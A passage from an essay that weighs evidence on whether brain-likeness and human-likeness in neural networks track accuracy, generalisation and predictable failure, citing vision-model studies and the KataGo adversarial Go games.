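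Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, had already found a decline across 135 networks. A network with 84.9% accuracy predicted neurons' responses no better than one with 74.3%. The recordings came from only two monkeys, which each saw 14 images, although the researchers recorded responses to many parts of each image.

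Other researchers disagree about the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks so that they could vary size and training data separately. As the networks grew, their match to neurons levelled off at about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but didn't fall. Their match to primates' behaviour kept improving.

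Comparisons with human brain scans are more favourable still. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, found a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy and similarity to the brain across 594 vision models. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, compared networks of the same type and found that larger ones matched the brain only slightly better. The smallest had an average score of 0.096, and one about 50 times its size had an average of 0.107.

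These results may be compatible. The overall correlation can still be positive if brain-likeness rises with accuracy across most networks and falls only among the best. The teams also used different brains and different measures. Some gains in brain-likeness may not reflect shared ways of seeing. According to *The Platonic Brain* (2026), larger models match recordings of human brain activity better because both signals change smoothly over time, though this may not apply to studies that use separate photographs. *Only Brains Align with Brains* suggests that the early rise may have come from general-purpose visual features that brains and networks share, rather than a shared way of recognising objects.

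Even the most favourable of these figures, a correlation of 0.53, gives the ranking little support, because it means that brain-likeness accounts for only about 28% of the variation in accuracy (0.53² ≈ 0.28). If Linsley and his colleagues are right, then among the most accurate networks, those less like a primate tend to be better at the task.

### Whether human-likeness helps a network generalise

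A defender of the ranking can reply that networks should be judged on whether they cope with unfamiliar images and learn from few examples, not on their ImageNet accuracy, because a network can score well on ImageNet by relying on watermarks.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested this with 491 networks and more than 425,000 human judgements of which images are alike. They expected a U-shaped relationship, in which the most and least humanlike networks do better than those in the middle. Suppose a person teaches a network about a new animal by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog than a cat?" If the network's own sense of similarity disagrees with the person's at random, half the time, the answers teach it nothing. If it disagrees nearly always, it can learn a great deal by reversing each answer.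 When the rate of disagreement is ε, each answer carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. This comes to about 0.53 bits when ε is either 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when ε is 0.5.

The results roughly formed the expected U shape. On photographs chosen because they fool most networks, the five most humanlike networks by one measure were right 59.9% of the time, the five closest to average 10.3%, and the five least humanlike 30.9%. The theory explains the last figure only if those five networks disagree with people more often than chance would predict, because a network whose judgements were unrelated to people's would be at the bottom of the U. Groups of five are also small enough that one family of networks could affect the result. For example, all the networks in the BEiT family were very unlike people and good at learning from few examples.

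Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that resembling people is often sufficient for generalising well but not necessary. That favours human-likeness, and an experiment that changed the networks gives better evidence for it. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained existing networks to judge similarity more as people do. One network had represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. After the training, it grouped lizards with other animals. The networks also got better at learning new categories from a single example of each in 32 of 40 cases, and their accuracy on photographs that most networks misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

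So human-likeness can make a network more general. But people chose the categories in these tests, which gives an advantage to networks that group things as people do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accept that human ways of representing a problem may not help in fields such as protein folding, where a system has to fit the physics.

The benefit also depends on what kind of human-likeness researchers measure. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes a test of whether people can recognise an image created so that a network treats it as equivalent to a natural one. Networks that did better on this test were no better at coping with unfamiliar kinds of image. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also reviews mixed evidence. Training networks to match monkeys' neural activity made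 them harder to fool and made them behave more like people, but networks that are hard to fool for other reasons still make different errors from ours.

### Failures that are hard to foresee

Unhumanlike shortcuts sometimes fail badly outside the conditions in which a network learned them. A network that recognises a product by the seller's watermark will fail on a customer's own photograph. The language models that Beger and colleagues tested often completed a puzzle's grid but couldn't use its rule in other ways. A shortcut can also go unsuspected for a long time because it works so well.

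The Go program KataGo plays better than any professional, but in 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat it in 14 of 15 games. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while playing decoy moves elsewhere on the board. Human players would easily spot the danger, but KataGo didn't react until it was too late. Researchers had discovered the weakness only by training another program to look for one.

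This suggests a better reason to pay attention to how far a process is from human thought. We know from long experience when people are likely to fail and when they aren't. A tired person may forget to carry a digit when adding, but someone who has learned to recognise cows will still recognise them on a beach. We use this experience to decide which cases to test and which to take for granted. With an unfamiliar process, we may take the wrong cases for granted. *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision* cites work by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks that had learned to cope with one kind of image distortion failed on another that looks very similar to people. An engineer who judged by eye would have expected the networks to cope with both.

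The argument is sound, but it depends on what we currently know, and we can learn more. The Claude model doesn't add the way people are taught to at school, yet once researchers had traced its method, anyone could work out that too inaccurate an estimate would make the answer wrong by exactly 10. Human-likeness is also an uncertain guide to when a process will fail, because people often misjudge their own reasoning, and a familiar process may fail when a machine uses it at a speed or scale that no person could.

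A defender might answer that this still gives us a ranking. If two diagnostic programs have the same test scores and all we know besides is that one works more like a doctor, it is reasonable to trust that one first. Similarly, a doctor may prefer an old drug to a new one that did equally well in trials, because decades of use have revealed the old drug's side effects. She is being cautious about an unfamiliar drug without concluding that its chemistry is inferior, and a few more years of evidence may change her mind. The preference for the more humanlike program is the same kind of caution, and it should weaken as people test the other program in more varied conditions or find out how it works.

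This kind of caution also doesn't help us choose between explanations of something a model has already done. A model's answer about Maxi might come from tracking his belief or from some unfamiliar process. The unfamiliar process may be more worrying for anyone who has to rely on the model. That is a reason to find out which explanation is true, but it doesn't make either more likely.
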